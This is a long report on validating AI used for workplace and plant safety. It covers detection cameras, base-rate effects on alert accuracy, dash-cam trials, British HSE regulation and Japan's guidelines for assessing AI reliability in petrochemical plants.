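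### Three uses of AI in functional safety

Protection that doesn't depend on the trained model changes how much evidence the model needs. In ISO/IEC TR 5469, the 2024 technical report from which the IET took its order of preference, the standards bodies distinguish three uses of AI:

- AI carries out the safety function itself, as when a trained model detects a person and stops the crane.
- A conventional safety function protects people from equipment that AI controls. A certified light curtain around the soldering robot would be an example.
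- Engineers use AI to develop a safety function. A language model might help write the software for an ordinary emergency stop, and the finished crane need not contain any AI.

If a light curtain surrounds the robot, the model's mistakes don't endanger anyone outside it, and the usual light curtain calculations apply. If AI was used only to help with development, engineers can check the finished software like any other, provided they don't skip checks because its output sounded confident.

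This suggests using conventional protection for the crane wherever the work allows it. If nobody needs to be in the hall during lifting, light curtains could stop the crane when someone enters. The trained model would then be an assistance system for the areas where people have to work close to the load.

TR 5469 sets no requirements. ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. The parts were still drafts in 2025, so a crane maker should check which are final before citing them in a contract.

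### When a safety case confirms itself

The best-known failure of a safety case is that of a British military Nimrod aircraft, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case, completed not long before, had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people preparing it had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had been in service for some 30 years. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson argues more generally that people whose task is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't.

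AMLAS is open to this criticism. A developer may justify a gap in the data, and the method has no fixed standard for a good justification. It also sets no maximum miss rate and doesn't always require an outside examiner. A company could produce all 34 pieces of evidence for a crane's detection system that misses one person in seven, if its original safety requirement was weak enough.

Defenders of safety cases reply that critics can at least attack an argument that is written down. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, but as short documents written by people who know the equipment. AMLAS also directly addresses Leveson's objection through hidden verification data, which a separate team collects to try to make the model fail. This is a good answer if the team is independent and the company publishes, or at least keeps a record of, the failures.

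The crane example shows why auditors need to do more than read the documents. An auditor could accept an average precision of 0.84 without learning how many people the model missed, or approve 76 test scans without noticing that they show only ten people. Spending a day in the hall as well, with a load on the hook and workers the developers have never met, would give the auditor a much better chance of discovering that the model misses anyone who kneels.

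## Cameras that watch for missing helmets, vehicles and tired drivers

A building firm can buy cameras that alert a supervisor when someone isn't wearing a helmet, or that warn a driver when a person is close to the vehicle. Haulage companies fit driver-facing cameras that sound an alarm when they detect a phone or closing eyes. These systems are advisory, meaning they leave the action to a person, and an employer in Britain can usually start using one without certification.

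The market is crowded. *Making safety tech work* (Fan and Authried, 2026), a paper for an international network on industrial safety, describes buyers who have little idea how much safety a product will provide for its cost.

### What HSE learned from 247 uses of AI

*Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors* (Chambers, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) is the best overview of how British employers use AI. Researchers at the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace regulator, asked HSE staff for examples and ran an anonymous survey, mainly through LinkedIn, from August to November 2024. They received 294 entries and removed 47 that were duplicates, complaints about AI or wish lists. The remaining 247 uses came from 14 sectors, and the survey supplied 150 of them.

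| Type of use | Share of the 247 |
|---|---|
| Health and safety management, mostly writing documents | 25.9% |
| Control of plant and equipment | 21.0% |
| Occupational monitoring, including cameras that watch people | 16.2% |
| Maintenance | 3.6% |
| Other | 33.2% |

In a finer classification, computer vision made up 10.1% of uses and driver monitoring 9.3%, or about 48 uses together. Construction firms mostly used computer vision to detect missing protective equipment and people in exclusion zones. Logistics and transport accounted for 78% of driver monitoring.

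These shares describe only the people who answered and can't be generalised to British industry. People who use AI and like talking about it on LinkedIn are more likely to reply. The researchers had no time to pilot the questions. They sorted the free-text answers with a language model, which chose the right broad category for about 84% of a sample of 100.

For 23.5% of the computer vision uses, respondents didn't know what kind of AI was involved. Chambers and colleagues infer that firms frequently buy complete camera systems without realising they contain a neural network. That may be true, but computer vision accounted for only about 25 uses (10.1% of 247), so the figure probably represents six answers or fewer. A buyer can manage without knowing the type of network. Not knowing how often the camera misses workers without helmets is a bigger problem, and the survey didn't ask about that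 directly.

Chambers and colleagues asked users how they make sure their systems are reliable. Users mentioned human approval of important decisions, staff training, testing before use, regular audits and backup systems without AI. Some had a third party review the system, though this could be another department of the same company. The paper doesn't report how many users did each of these things or what the tests found.

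One survey respondent had cameras across a whole site that flagged missing protective equipment and traffic violations. Supervisors reviewed the results, and the system took no disciplinary action by itself. The site had practical problems with poor connections, blind spots and several alerts for the same event. Across the survey, users complained most often about the quality and availability of data. They also reported a lack of skilled staff and trouble connecting AI to older systems. Some worried that workers would become less vigilant, or would get so many warnings that they learned to ignore the important ones.

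### The law asks for a risk assessment, not a certificate

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable". This means an employer may stop adding precautions only when their cost would be grossly out of proportion to the risk they remove. The Act mostly leaves employers to decide how to meet this duty. In its 2026 statement on AI, HSE explains that the same duty covers AI. An employer whose use of AI affects health and safety must assess and control the risks, including cyber attacks.

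So an employer can install a camera that detects missing helmets, and the first outside check may come when an inspector visits or someone is hurt. If HSE prosecutes, the employer must prove under the Act that doing more was not reasonably practicable, which would be difficult without test records.

HSE has also tried to learn about these products before accidents happen. In 2023 it helped run a "sandbox", a project in which technology firms, construction companies and the regulator work through the obstacles to using new products. Six start-ups took part alongside seven large construction and infrastructure organisations, including Balfour Beatty and Heathrow Airport (KHL, *Six startups selected for first regulatory sandbox for industrial safetytech*). One start-up, Machine Eye, uses cameras and a trained model to detect people near machines. HSE's *Sharing knowledge and new technologies*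 describes Machine Eye and four other products from the finished project, but gives no detection rates. The sandbox was set up to find obstacles to adoption, so it should not count as a test of the products. A successor, the Smarter Regulation Sandbox, followed.

An earlier version of HSE's statement, dated 31 December 2025, contained no promise of guidance. In the 2026 version, HSE plans new guidance on AI during 2026/27 and a consultation on changing the accident-reporting regulations. That consultation is a chance to add a question about whether a camera was watching when the accident happened and whether it gave a warning. HSE's *Annual science review* (2026) also lists work on AI standards for systems that detect people. Safety Solutions' *Safe Work Australia releases guidance on managing AI risks* reports that Australia's national body has already published advice on managing AI risks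 in consultation with workers.

### Why two alerts in three can be wrong

Suppose workers walk past a site's cameras 10,000 times a day, and on 1% of these passes they aren't wearing a helmet. The system detects 95% of the passes without a helmet (its sensitivity) and raises no alarm on 98% of the passes with one (its specificity).

Of 10,000 passes, 100 are by people without a helmet. The system correctly flags 95 of these and misses five. It also gives false alerts on 2% of the other 9,900 passes, or 198. Only 95 of the 293 alerts, about a third, are correct.

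The result depends heavily on how many people already wear their helmets:

| Passes without a helmet | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 475 | 190 | 71% |
| 1% | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| 0.1% | about 10 | 200 | 5% |

If the camera persuades more people to wear helmets, each alert becomes less likely to be correct, even though the model hasn't changed. For the same reason, a supplier who demonstrates the system at a site where many people go without helmets will get better-looking results than a customer whose workers usually wear them.

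If checking an alert on video takes a minute, a supervisor would need almost five hours a day to check all 293, and would spend more than three of those hours on people who were wearing helmets. A supervisor with 100 minutes to spare could check about 100 alerts and would find about 32 of the 100 people without helmets, even though the supplier's data sheet gives a sensitivity of 95%.

If the supplier raises the alert threshold so that sensitivity falls to 80% and specificity rises to 99.8%, the system gives 80 true and 20 false alerts. The supervisor can check them all in the same 100 minutes and finds 80 workers without helmets instead of 32. The less sensitive setting protects more people because the supervisor has time to check every alert. It may also help keep the supervisor's trust, since four in five alerts are now correct. Hospitals face the same trade-off with sepsis alarms.

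A detection threshold that misses one person in five can work for helmets because a miss is usually not urgent. The same person will probably pass another camera within the hour, perhaps in better light. That threshold would be hard to defend in a system that warns when someone is behind a reversing lorry, because the system has only one chance to detect them.

### What an employer would have to test and record

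Suppliers measure a system's sensitivity on their own images, but lighting, camera height and clothing vary from site to site. *Human Pose Estimation for Real-World Deployment*, a 2026 review of software that locates people's bodies in images, notes that standard test data rarely include views from high cameras, dust, helmets or workers half hidden by equipment. The employer therefore needs some results from its own site.

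Checking for false alerts is the easy part of validating a camera system. *Evaluation of Machine Vision-Based Automated Detection of Freeway Incidents* describes a procedure for road cameras that a building site could copy. The researchers watched the video behind every alert, checked that the camera had been pointing the right way, and used written definitions to mark the alert true or false. Two people took part in the checking.

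As with the log of Monarch's driverless tractor, the alerts don't show which people the camera missed. Searching ordinary footage for them is slow, because a reviewer would have to watch 1,000 passes to find about ten people without helmets. It is quicker to ask workers to take off their helmets and walk past a camera where nothing can fall on them. If the camera misses 15 of 300 such passes, the miss rate is probably between 3% and 8%, provided the passes include enough different people and conditions.

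A camera can have high overall sensitivity and still miss many bare heads in some conditions. If it detects 97% of bare heads on the day shift and 77% on the night shift, and the night shift makes a tenth of the passes, its overall sensitivity is 95%. The employer should therefore stage some passes at night, in rain and with hoods up, and include people of different heights and skin colours. The employer should also consider religious head coverings, because turban-wearing Sikhs are exempt from helmet rules in most British workplaces and a helmet camera could report them every day for doing something lawful.

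A useful record would contain:

- the position of each camera, the software version and the alert threshold, with the date of every change
- the number of staged passes and misses, separately for each shift, type of weather and group of workers
- the number of alerts each day, how many someone checked, how many were right, and how long it took anyone to act
- the hours when a camera was off, dirty or out of position

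An advisory system often fails without anyone noticing. A camera with mud on its lens sends no alerts, so its weekly report looks the same as it would if everyone had worn a helmet. Having one person walk past each camera without a helmet at the start of a shift would expose this kind of failure. The employer should repeat this test if the supplier installs a new model.

### Tests on tracks and building sites

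The most detailed recent figures come from trucking. For *AI Dash Cam Performance Testing* (2025), the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute tested a camera system from Nauto on a test track in late 2024. In a heavy truck, the system gave an alert every time the driver made a phone call, sent a text, used a phone in their lap or left off the seat belt, but in only half of the trials in which the truck followed another vehicle too closely.

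The researchers then drove a lighter vehicle towards a dummy car, pedestrian or motorcycle. By day, the system warned of a collision in at least 80% of trials. At night it did so in 50% or fewer, and it never warned an undistracted driver about the pedestrian. Depending on the task, between 7% and 25% of warnings came too late, after the point at which the driver had to swerve. A fleet manager who knew only the results for phones would have no reason to suspect these failures.

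The institute's test is fairly independent, but a sponsor selected the tasks and there was only one driver. None of the tasks involved tiredness, so good results for phones can't support a claim that a camera recognises a tired driver. A phone in the hand is easy to define and stage, whereas drowsiness develops slowly and looks different from person to person. A fair test of drowsiness detection would need many sleep-deprived volunteers, in a simulator or with a second driver ready to take over.

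An earlier test by the same institute led to a legal dispute. In *AI Dash Cam Performance Benchmark Testing*, Camden, Soccolich and colleagues (2023) compared cameras from Motive, Samsara and Lytx, with funding from Motive. Motive then advertised that its camera had alerted drivers to unsafe behaviour 86% of the time, against 21% for Samsara's. But Camden and colleagues note that the seat-belt alert on the Samsara camera had not been properly enabled. They also did not examine false alerts in depth, and a camera can score highly in a test that counts only correct alerts even if it also gives many false ones.

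Samsara sued Motive for false advertising in federal court, and Motive had the claims moved to private arbitration. In February 2026 the arbitrator awarded Samsara $30.3 million, partly over the benchmark studies, according to FreightWaves' *Samsara awarded $30M over Motive's marketing claims; Motive beats patent infringement case* (2026). A notice on the product page for Motive's *AI Dashcam* now states that the arbitrator ruled its claims of being three to four times better "literally false". Transport Topics' *Motive Faces $30M Arbitration Loss but Wins ITC Patent Case* reports that Samsara's chief legal officer wants the decision, which is sealed, to be published. Fleets choosing a camera would benefit from reading the arbitrator's reasons.

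The published evidence is thinner for building sites. *Vision-enabled detection of safety helmet compliance in construction zones* (2026) describes trials at civil, building and electrical construction sites, where groups of real workers, some in helmets and some not, lifted, assembled and operated machinery. The setting is suitable, but the paper illustrates its results with pictures of detected helmets, which don't show how many bare heads the system missed. A research review in *Passive Construction Site Safety Monitoring via Persona-Scaffolded Adversarial Chain-of-Thought VLM Verification* (2026) finds that detectors of protective equipment consistently get worse when the light changes, when something hides the worker or when people stand close together, all of which happen when groups work on a building site.

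Newer products use vision-language models, which take a picture and a written question and answer in words. A supervisor could ask whether anyone is inside an excavator's swing zone without setting up a special detector. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (Zhou, 2026) tested two such models on 355 pairs of constructed images. Each pair showed the same scene, excavator and worker, with the worker near the machine in one image and well clear of it in the other.

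Qwen2.5-VL-7B classified 74% of the safe scenes as hazardous, and InternVL3.5-8B classified all of them as hazardous. In effect, InternVL3.5-8B was detecting pictures that contained a worker and an excavator. If the worker were in danger in 10 of 1,000 such scenes, even Qwen2.5-VL-7B would give over 700 false alerts.

Zhou could read the worker's position from the models' internal signals, and the models gave the near scene a higher hazard score than the far one in 79% and 73% of pairs. But the presence of both worker and machine counted for more in the answer. When Zhou made Qwen's decision depend on its internal signal for position, its specificity rose from 36% to 58% at the same sensitivity, which still leaves a false alert in 42% of safe scenes. Both models are small, and larger ones may do better. Anyone selling a product based on such a model should repeat the test, which needs only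 pairs of pictures.

### Did injuries fall, or only alerts?

A drop in alerts is weak evidence that a workplace has become safer. Workers may have started wearing helmets, but they may also have found a route around the camera, or the supplier may have raised the threshold for an alert.

Samsara analysed crash rates at more than 2,600 fleets over their first 30 months with its products, according to FreightWaves' *AI safety solutions see 73% reduction in crash rates, Samsara report*. Among fleets with at least 175 vehicles, the crash rate fell by 73% for those using all of its AI safety products, compared with 37% for large fleets overall (Construction Equipment's *Study Shows Big Safety Gains With A.I., Dual Cameras*). But the fleets chose what to buy. A company that pays for cameras, alerts and driver coaching is probably also working on safety in other ways, and one that buys them after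 an unusually bad year would see some improvement anyway. The cameras may well help, but the comparison can't separate their effect from these other influences.

The American Transportation Research Institute (ATRI), the trucking industry's research body, is attempting a more careful comparison. Its *Driver-Facing Camera Data Collection Form* (2026) collects carriers' safety data from the year before they installed driver-facing cameras and from a year after every truck had one, with a separate survey for carriers that have none. ATRI accepted data until 24 July 2026 (Truck Driver News, *Driver Facing Cameras Are Focus of New ATRI Research*, 2026). The technology section of ATRI's *Highlighted Research*, which runs to September 2026, lists the form but no results.

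Pooling data from many carriers is essential. If one carrier has 20 crashes in the year before installing cameras and 14 in the year after, its crashes have fallen by 30%, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that large nearly four times in ten. Carriers without cameras will help to show the general trend, though carriers that volunteer their figures may be those whose crashes fell.

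A large construction company could run a better study than either of these. It could install cameras on 100 sites, record without alerts for three months, then turn the alerts on at 50 randomly chosen sites and compare injuries and near misses between the two groups over the following year. Serious injuries would probably still be too rare to show whether the alerts work, but near misses between people and vehicles might be common enough.

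### Honest data depend on the workers

Near misses are useful only if workers report them and do not interfere with the cameras. At HSE's annual meeting in July 2025, Rob McGill, national health and safety officer of the union Unite, complained of excessive AI monitoring in workplaces he had visited. HSE's chief executive, Sarah Albon, replied that AI can quickly protect a worker who is not wearing protective equipment or has stepped out of a safe area, and that employers should consult unions in advance (British Safety Council, *HSE defends use of AI for protecting workers at AGM*). British regulations dating from 1977 already require employers to consult union safety representatives in good time about the health and safety effects of new technology.

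Consulting workers also has a practical benefit, because they know where afternoon glare obscures a camera's view, which shortcut people take behind the vehicles and why people take their helmets off. If the helmets don't fit over winter hoods, providing ones that do will increase helmet use more than alerts will.

Discipline is the hardest part of using these cameras. If an alert can cost someone a day's pay, workers have a reason to turn a camera aside and keep quiet about near misses. Supervisors with a target for alerts have a reason to mark true ones as false. The site in HSE's survey ruled out automatic discipline, but that still allows a manager to watch the clip and decide to punish the worker. An employer that wants reliable data could promise to use the footage for discipline only in cases such as deliberately endangering others, and agree on those cases with the workforce in writing.

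Truck drivers have similar concerns. In ATRI's 2023 research, trucking companies said they avoided driver-facing cameras because of privacy, confusion over how they could use the video, and fear that it would make a driver's negligence look worse (HDT's *4 Ways Fleets Can Address Truck Driver Privacy Concerns About Dash Cams*). ATRI recommends that, as far as possible, only safety managers have access to the footage. Motive's camera lets an administrator switch off the driver-facing lens, but it also offers managers a live view. Drivers need to know which of these settings their employer has chosen.

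Research on new systems tends to neglect such effects. *Evaluating User Safety Aspects of AI-Based Systems in Industrial Occupational Safety* (Huber, Anzengruber-Tanase and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 papers proposing AI systems to protect workers and found that the papers covered some of the risks these systems create much less than others.

### How much regulation does a warning need?

There is a good case for leaving most advisory systems to the general duty. A camera that detects 19 of every 20 workers without helmets is still useful, because a supervisor alone might see only a few of them. An approval procedure would add cost and delay, and the American press rule shows that a demanding procedure can keep a useful technology out altogether. Employers may already be too cautious. When HSE announced joint guidance on robots that work beside people, its chief scientific adviser, Andrew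 Curran, said that health and safety law contained no barrier to adopting them but that firms feared breaking it (HSE, *Britain's health and safety regulator to create its first ever joint industry guidance for collaborative robotics in the workplace*, 2026). Clear guidance would address that fear at lower cost than certificates.

The objection is that people come to rely on a warning as if it were protection. Suppose a driver who looks carefully fails to notice one person in 100 behind the vehicle. Adding a camera that misses one in 20 would cut this to one in 2,000 if the driver kept looking as carefully and the camera's misses were independent of the driver's. If the driver instead stopped looking and waited for the alarm, one person in 20 would go unnoticed, five times as many as with no camera.

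The camera still does some good as long as the driver alone would miss no more than one person in five. But if the camera misses half the people at night, it does harm once the driver alone would miss more than one in 50. A camera that works well by day could therefore make the night shift more dangerous, because drivers will have learned to trust it. HSE is investigating a related question, whether engineers in hazardous industries think less carefully when they use AI for part of the thinking (HSE, 2026).

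This suggests treating the two kinds of camera differently. For cameras that check for helmets, the general duty and a simple site test seem enough. For cameras that warn about vehicles, suppliers should publish miss rates by day and by night, and employers should first consider measures that don't depend on anyone reacting in time. Fan and Authried compare products using the hierarchy of controls, which ranks removing a hazard first and protective equipment such as helmets last. A fenced walkway that keeps people away from lorries ranks well above an alarm and works as well at night as in the day.

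HSE could use its planned guidance to ask employers to add one line to the risk assessment, stating what will protect a person the camera misses. An employer may find that nothing else protects someone crossing behind a reversing lorry after dark.

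## Japan's guidelines for AI in petrochemical plants

Three Japanese government bodies have written a voluntary, step-by-step method for testing machine-learning models used in refineries and chemical plants.

Japan's petrochemical plants are ageing and short of safety staff. Machine-learning models could help by estimating corrosion or detecting small changes across many sensors, but owners had no agreed way to check them. In interviews for the *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021), from the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, one owner said it would use AI only on non-critical equipment, which may not need inspecting anyway. An AI vendor said it had trouble convincing customers that its product was reliable. The labour ministry (MHLW)'s overview, *プラント保安分野のAI導入促進の取り組み*, adds that owners found it hard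 to explain AI's safety to local governments and residents.

The Liaison Council brings together the industry ministry (METI), the labour ministry (MHLW) and the Fire and Disaster Management Agency (FDMA). It published the first edition of the guidelines in November 2020 and a second in March 2021. METI's *令和２年度新エネルギー等の保安規制高度化事業* (2021), a report by the Mitsubishi Research Institute, describes the trials with real systems that the Council drew on between the two editions.

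Most of the method comes from the *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline*, which Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) published in 2020 for all industries. The Liaison Council kept the guideline's structure and added advice on five typical uses and a way to judge plant risks. It left out AIST's fairness requirements because the models assess equipment, not people, but noted that fairness may matter if the data include pictures of employees or their conversations.

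### From the plant's needs to the model

The method starts with quality in use, which is what the whole system must achieve for the people who use it. For example, a system that detects corrosion in photographs of pipes should not miss any pipe that needs an engineer's inspection. External quality is what the model must do to make this possible, such as rarely classifying a corroded pipe as sound. Internal quality covers how developers choose the data, build the model and maintain it.

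External quality has two parts, risk avoidance and performance. Risk avoidance concerns errors that could injure someone or cause serious losses, such as missing corrosion. Performance concerns errors that waste time and money, such as sending an engineer to an undamaged pipe. One unnecessary inspection does little harm, so performance is judged on the long-run average.

Performance has three levels. Level 0 is for early trials with no target yet, and level 1 is for targets that the developers will try to reach. Level 2 applies when the system is useless unless the model reaches its target, or when a contract requires the target. The Liaison Council also recommends level 2 for an especially demanding target, but AIST's guideline does not.

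The levels for risk avoidance are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1. Level 1 corresponds to SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level. The functional safety standards set no special requirements below SIL 1, where ordinary quality control is enough for conventional software. Machine learning has no equally established quality control, so AIST divided this range into levels 0, 0.1 and 0.2.

### Setting the risk level

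The company first decides whether it needs a SIL assessment of all the safety systems involved. It can skip this if a recognised risk assessment has shown the plant to be safe, or if proven independent systems protect the plant whatever the model does. It then looks up the risk level in the Liaison Council's table, simplified here:

| Worst result of an error | The model's result takes effect directly | A person confirms the model's decision | The model only informs a person's decision |
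|---|---|---|---|
| Death, disabling injury, or direct damage of at least ¥100 million | SIL assessment | SIL assessment | SIL assessment |
| Injury needing medical attention, or at least ¥10 million | SIL assessment | SIL assessment | 0.2 |
| At most a scratch, or less than ¥10 million | SIL assessment | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| The same, but people can easily avoid it | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| No injury and insignificant loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |

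If human and financial damage fall in different rows, the company must use the more serious one. The company can't choose a lower level by arguing that an error is unlikely, because the table treats every error as highly probable.

Where the table calls for a SIL assessment, the company can carry one out or redesign the system. The risk level is 1 if the assessment assigns SIL 1 to the model and 0.2 if it assigns no SIL. The guidelines forbid giving a model SIL 2 or higher, so the company must redesign the system if the assessment gives that result.

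Conventional protection can lower the risk level in two ways. An independent safety system, such as an interlock that shuts a plant down when the pressure is too high, works whether or not the model is right. It makes the worst result of an error less serious, which moves the machine-learning system to a lower row. An external safety mechanism checks the model's output and blocks or corrects it, for example by rejecting a recommended temperature above the safe limit. It lowers the level by one step, such as from 0.2 to 0.1, if it runs constantly and its design is based on a SIL assessment.

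Adding a second trained model does not allow the same reduction. The Liaison Council considers it difficult at present to gain reliability by combining models, which is consistent with evidence from crane detectors that errors tend to occur together.

Human involvement also lowers the level, but a person who only confirms alerts can catch false alarms but not missed faults. For pipe photographs, the guidelines apply the strictest column because nobody looks at a pipe once the model has classed it as needing no inspection. Mitsubishi Chemical and the technology company NEC continue their ordinary patrols alongside a system of this kind. The Liaison Council's *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021) notes that the strictest column would apply if engineers stopped confirming the pictures that the model had graded "no problem".

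### Eight internal qualities

The risk and performance levels together determine how strict the requirements for internal quality are:

- Level 1 applies for risk level 0.1 or performance level 1.
- Level 2 applies for risk level 0.2 or performance level 2.
- Level 3 applies for risk level 1.

If the two give different levels, the higher one applies. At level 1, for instance, developers investigate and record the main causes of poor quality. At level 2 they must analyse these causes, and their effect on the whole system, with a degree of engineering completeness.

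The next table applies the eight qualities to a model that predicts pipe wall thickness. The Liaison Council gives no pipe-specific advice on correctness, stability or software, so those three examples are only illustrations.

| Internal quality | What it means | Example for pipe walls |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency of requirement analysis | Define the situations the model must handle | Limit the model to one type of corrosion |
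| Coverage for distinguished problem cases | Plan data for risky combinations of conditions | Include differences in climate and salt from the sea |
| Coverage of datasets | Collect enough data for each situation | Cover the full range of contents, flow rates, materials and pressures |
| Uniformity of datasets | Match how often each situation occurs in use | Look for ranges with few measurements, where predictions may be poor |
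| Correctness of the trained model | Get the test data right | Compare predicted and measured thickness |
| Stability of the trained model | Respond sensibly to similar but new data | Check that a tiny change in flow doesn't cause a large jump |
| Reliability of underlying software | Make sure that the programs work | Get the same result on the plant's computer as in development |
| Maintainability of qualities in use | Keep the quality from declining | Compare predictions with the actual pipe when someone replaces it |

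The guidelines call for developers to balance coverage and uniformity, which can conflict. If one measurement in 200 shows rapid corrosion, a representative sample of 1,000 contains only about five such cases. Developers may need many more to train and test the model, but adding them makes rapid corrosion more common in the data than it is in reality.

### Yokogawa's prediction of pipe walls

Many plant owners measure the thickness of their pipe walls between once a month and once a year. Corrosion can speed up between measurements, and replacing pipes early to be safe is expensive. Yokogawa, a maker of industrial control equipment, built one model that estimates the current thickness from data such as flow rate, temperature and pressure. A second model uses this estimate to predict the thickness 30 days later. A maintenance engineer then decides whether to measure the pipe, according to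 the Liaison Council's summary.

The system must not overlook a pipe that needs measuring, and it should eliminate unnecessary maintenance. Overestimating the thickness of a pipe wall can lead to a leak, so this error falls under risk avoidance, while underestimating it leads to unnecessary work and falls under performance.

Suppose a pipe needs replacing at 5 mm and the engineer orders a measurement when the prediction falls to 5.5 mm. If the wall loses 0.1 mm a month and the measurement takes a month to arrange, the model can safely overestimate the thickness by up to 0.4 mm. With a larger overestimate, the wall could be thinner than 5 mm before anyone measures it. An underestimate of 0.4 mm would only lead to measuring the pipe four months early. The guidelines set no such limits, so the owner and the vendor have to agree on them.

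The summary doesn't state which levels Yokogawa chose or how large the models' errors were, but the risk table shows what the choice depends on. In the Liaison Council's general version of this system, nothing corrects the predictions and no independent system prevents a leak. The right-hand column applies because the engineer makes the decision. The level then depends on what is in the pipe:

- If a leak could kill someone, the company needs a SIL assessment.
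- If it could cause a burn that needs treatment, the risk level is 0.2 and internal quality must reach level 2.
- If it could cause no more than a scratch and less than ¥10 million of damage, the risk level is 0.1. Internal level 1 is then enough, unless the owner sets performance at level 2 to save as much maintenance as possible.

The right-hand column is appropriate only if the engineer has some other reason to doubt a wrong prediction. An engineer who skips a measurement because the model predicts a thick wall has in effect let the model decide. Japan's High Pressure Gas Safety Act requires a measurement once a year, which limits how long an error can go unnoticed. However, sites with a special certification may use any inspection methods they judge adequate, so an error could go unnoticed for longer there.

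In a related project on the upper pipes of a refinery's distillation column, Yokogawa trained a model on two years of process data and periodic measurements at 20 locations. Repeated measurements at one location, like repeated pictures of one hand, add little evidence. If the developers kept five locations for testing and the model stayed within the permitted error at all five, it could still exceed the limit at up to 45% of similar locations, by the calculation used for hand detectors.

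Once the model is in use, engineers can gather more evidence by comparing each new measurement with the prediction. But if they measure only the pipes that the model predicts are thin, they will rarely find the pipes whose thickness it dangerously overestimates. They also need to measure some randomly chosen pipes that the model predicts are sound. The Liaison Council recommends checking the actual condition of each pipe when it is replaced and keeping extensive records of how developers built the model and what data they used. With those records, engineers can tell whether a later change has made the predictions worse.

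### Early signs of failures that rarely happen

A system that looks for early signs of trouble, typically between 20 minutes and a few days ahead, is much harder to validate than one that estimates pipe thickness. Engineers can check a thickness estimate with a gauge, but they cannot cause a plant failure to test a model.

The usual solution is to train the model only on normal operation, so that it flags anything unusual as a possible sign of failure. The engineering company Chiyoda and the refiner Seibu Oil built a model that predicts what a sensor should read from the rest of the plant's data. A large gap between the predicted and actual readings presumably suggests a fault. Neither method needs examples of failures for training, but someone with the right expertise must confirm that the training data come only from normal operation. Otherwise the model may treat readings from a slowly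 failing pump as normal.

Testing does require examples of failures, and the Liaison Council expects the model to detect at least the few real ones on record and some simulated cases that are clearly abnormal. Because real cases are so few, it asks developers to reduce missed signs "as much as possible" instead of setting a limit. It also asks them to verify the simulator thoroughly.

These tests can reveal that a model is bad, but passing them doesn't show that it is good. For a safety function that rarely has to act, SIL 1 allows up to one failure in ten demands. To demonstrate even that, a model would have to detect 29 independent real failures without a miss. Few plants will have had that many comparable failures. A company can simulate more, but only the kinds it thinks of. Clearly abnormal cases are also the easiest to detect, whereas early signs are often faint.

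False alarms are easier to measure because normal data are plentiful. A model that checks the plant once a minute and is wrong 0.1% of the time would still raise about 525 false alarms a year.

Companies could strengthen the evidence on missed faults by running the model silently for a year and comparing its alerts with the maintenance records. Minor faults, such as sticking valves, are more common than accidents, and engineers could stage some of them safely. Owners of similar pumps could also pool their failure data. The guidelines require a separate assessment for each plant, so pooled data could support a local test but not replace it.

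Weak evidence is acceptable here as long as the older protection stays in place. In the Liaison Council's version of the system, independent interlocks still protect the plant and operators still check the existing sensor data. But a listed benefit of Chiyoda and Seibu Oil's system is that operators can patrol less often. If an owner cuts patrols because the model seems reliable, the owner removes one way people might notice what the model has missed.

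The method is not always easy to apply, as the risk level for this kind of system shows. In an overview, the Liaison Council tentatively sets the level at 0.1, which leads to internal level 1. Its detailed example, however, places the system in the middle column of the risk table and assumes no external safety mechanism. That column has no 0.1, so the level would have to be 0.2, with stricter internal requirements, or 0 if an error could do no significant harm.

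Engineers also disagree about whether to act on an alert that nobody can explain. Some argue that an alert is unusable unless they know the cause of the abnormality. The Liaison Council accepts alerts based on correlation alone, provided the owner and the vendor agree and other measures keep the plant safe. This seems reasonable for an advisory system, because an operator can investigate an unexplained alert before changing anything.

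A plant's normal state also changes over time. Sunlight and wind affect sensor readings, so removing a neighbouring piece of equipment can make a model less accurate even if nobody touches the equipment it monitors. The Liaison Council recommends checking the model's accuracy after every major repair and at intervals based on how quickly the equipment ages.

### The record and who fills it in

A template accompanies the guidelines so that companies can record the result of each step. The second edition added explanatory comments to the template, answers to common questions and seven completed examples, according to FDMA's *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability*. The work is divided roughly as follows:

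| Stage | Who does the main work | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Plant system staff set the quality in use | Project planners, operators and maintenance engineers |
| Design | Plant system staff set the external quality and its levels | Field managers; safety staff review the protective systems |
| Development | Developers set the internal level and build the model | Quality staff for machine learning; field staff also provide data |
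| Testing and acceptance | Quality staff for the whole system test and accept it | Safety staff, plant system staff and field staff |
| Operation | Quality staff check all three kinds of quality, and developers update the model | Plant system staff and field staff |

Operators and maintenance engineers therefore have a say before the system is built and again when it is in use. They are well placed to notice that a supposedly normal week included a faulty valve. In the Liaison Council's example of how companies divide the roles, the AI vendor employs the quality staff for machine learning, so the people who check the model work for the company that sells it. The owner's staff can partly make up for this at acceptance, especially if they test the model on data the vendor has never received.

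A completed record lets an owner check which requirements the vendor has met and why the vendor set any aside. The vendor can check what the owner asked for, which helps if the owner later wants to use the model for something else. An inspector could check whether the interlock described in the record exists at the plant, whether someone still confirms the model's decisions, and whether the worst result of an error listed in the record matches the plant's own risk assessment. If the authorities want an explanation, the owner has to provide it. The guidelines don't give residents a right to see the record, although reassuring them was one reason for writing the guidelines.

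### What a level is worth

FDMA sent both editions to local fire authorities as advice under the Fire Organization Act (*プラント保安分野におけるAI信頼性評価ガイドライン等の送付について*, FDMA, 2020, and *プラント保安分野におけるAI信頼性評価ガイドラインの改定について*, FDMA, 2021). The 2020 notice describes a method for companies to assess the AI they introduce. No outside body has to examine the result, and existing legal duties still apply in full.

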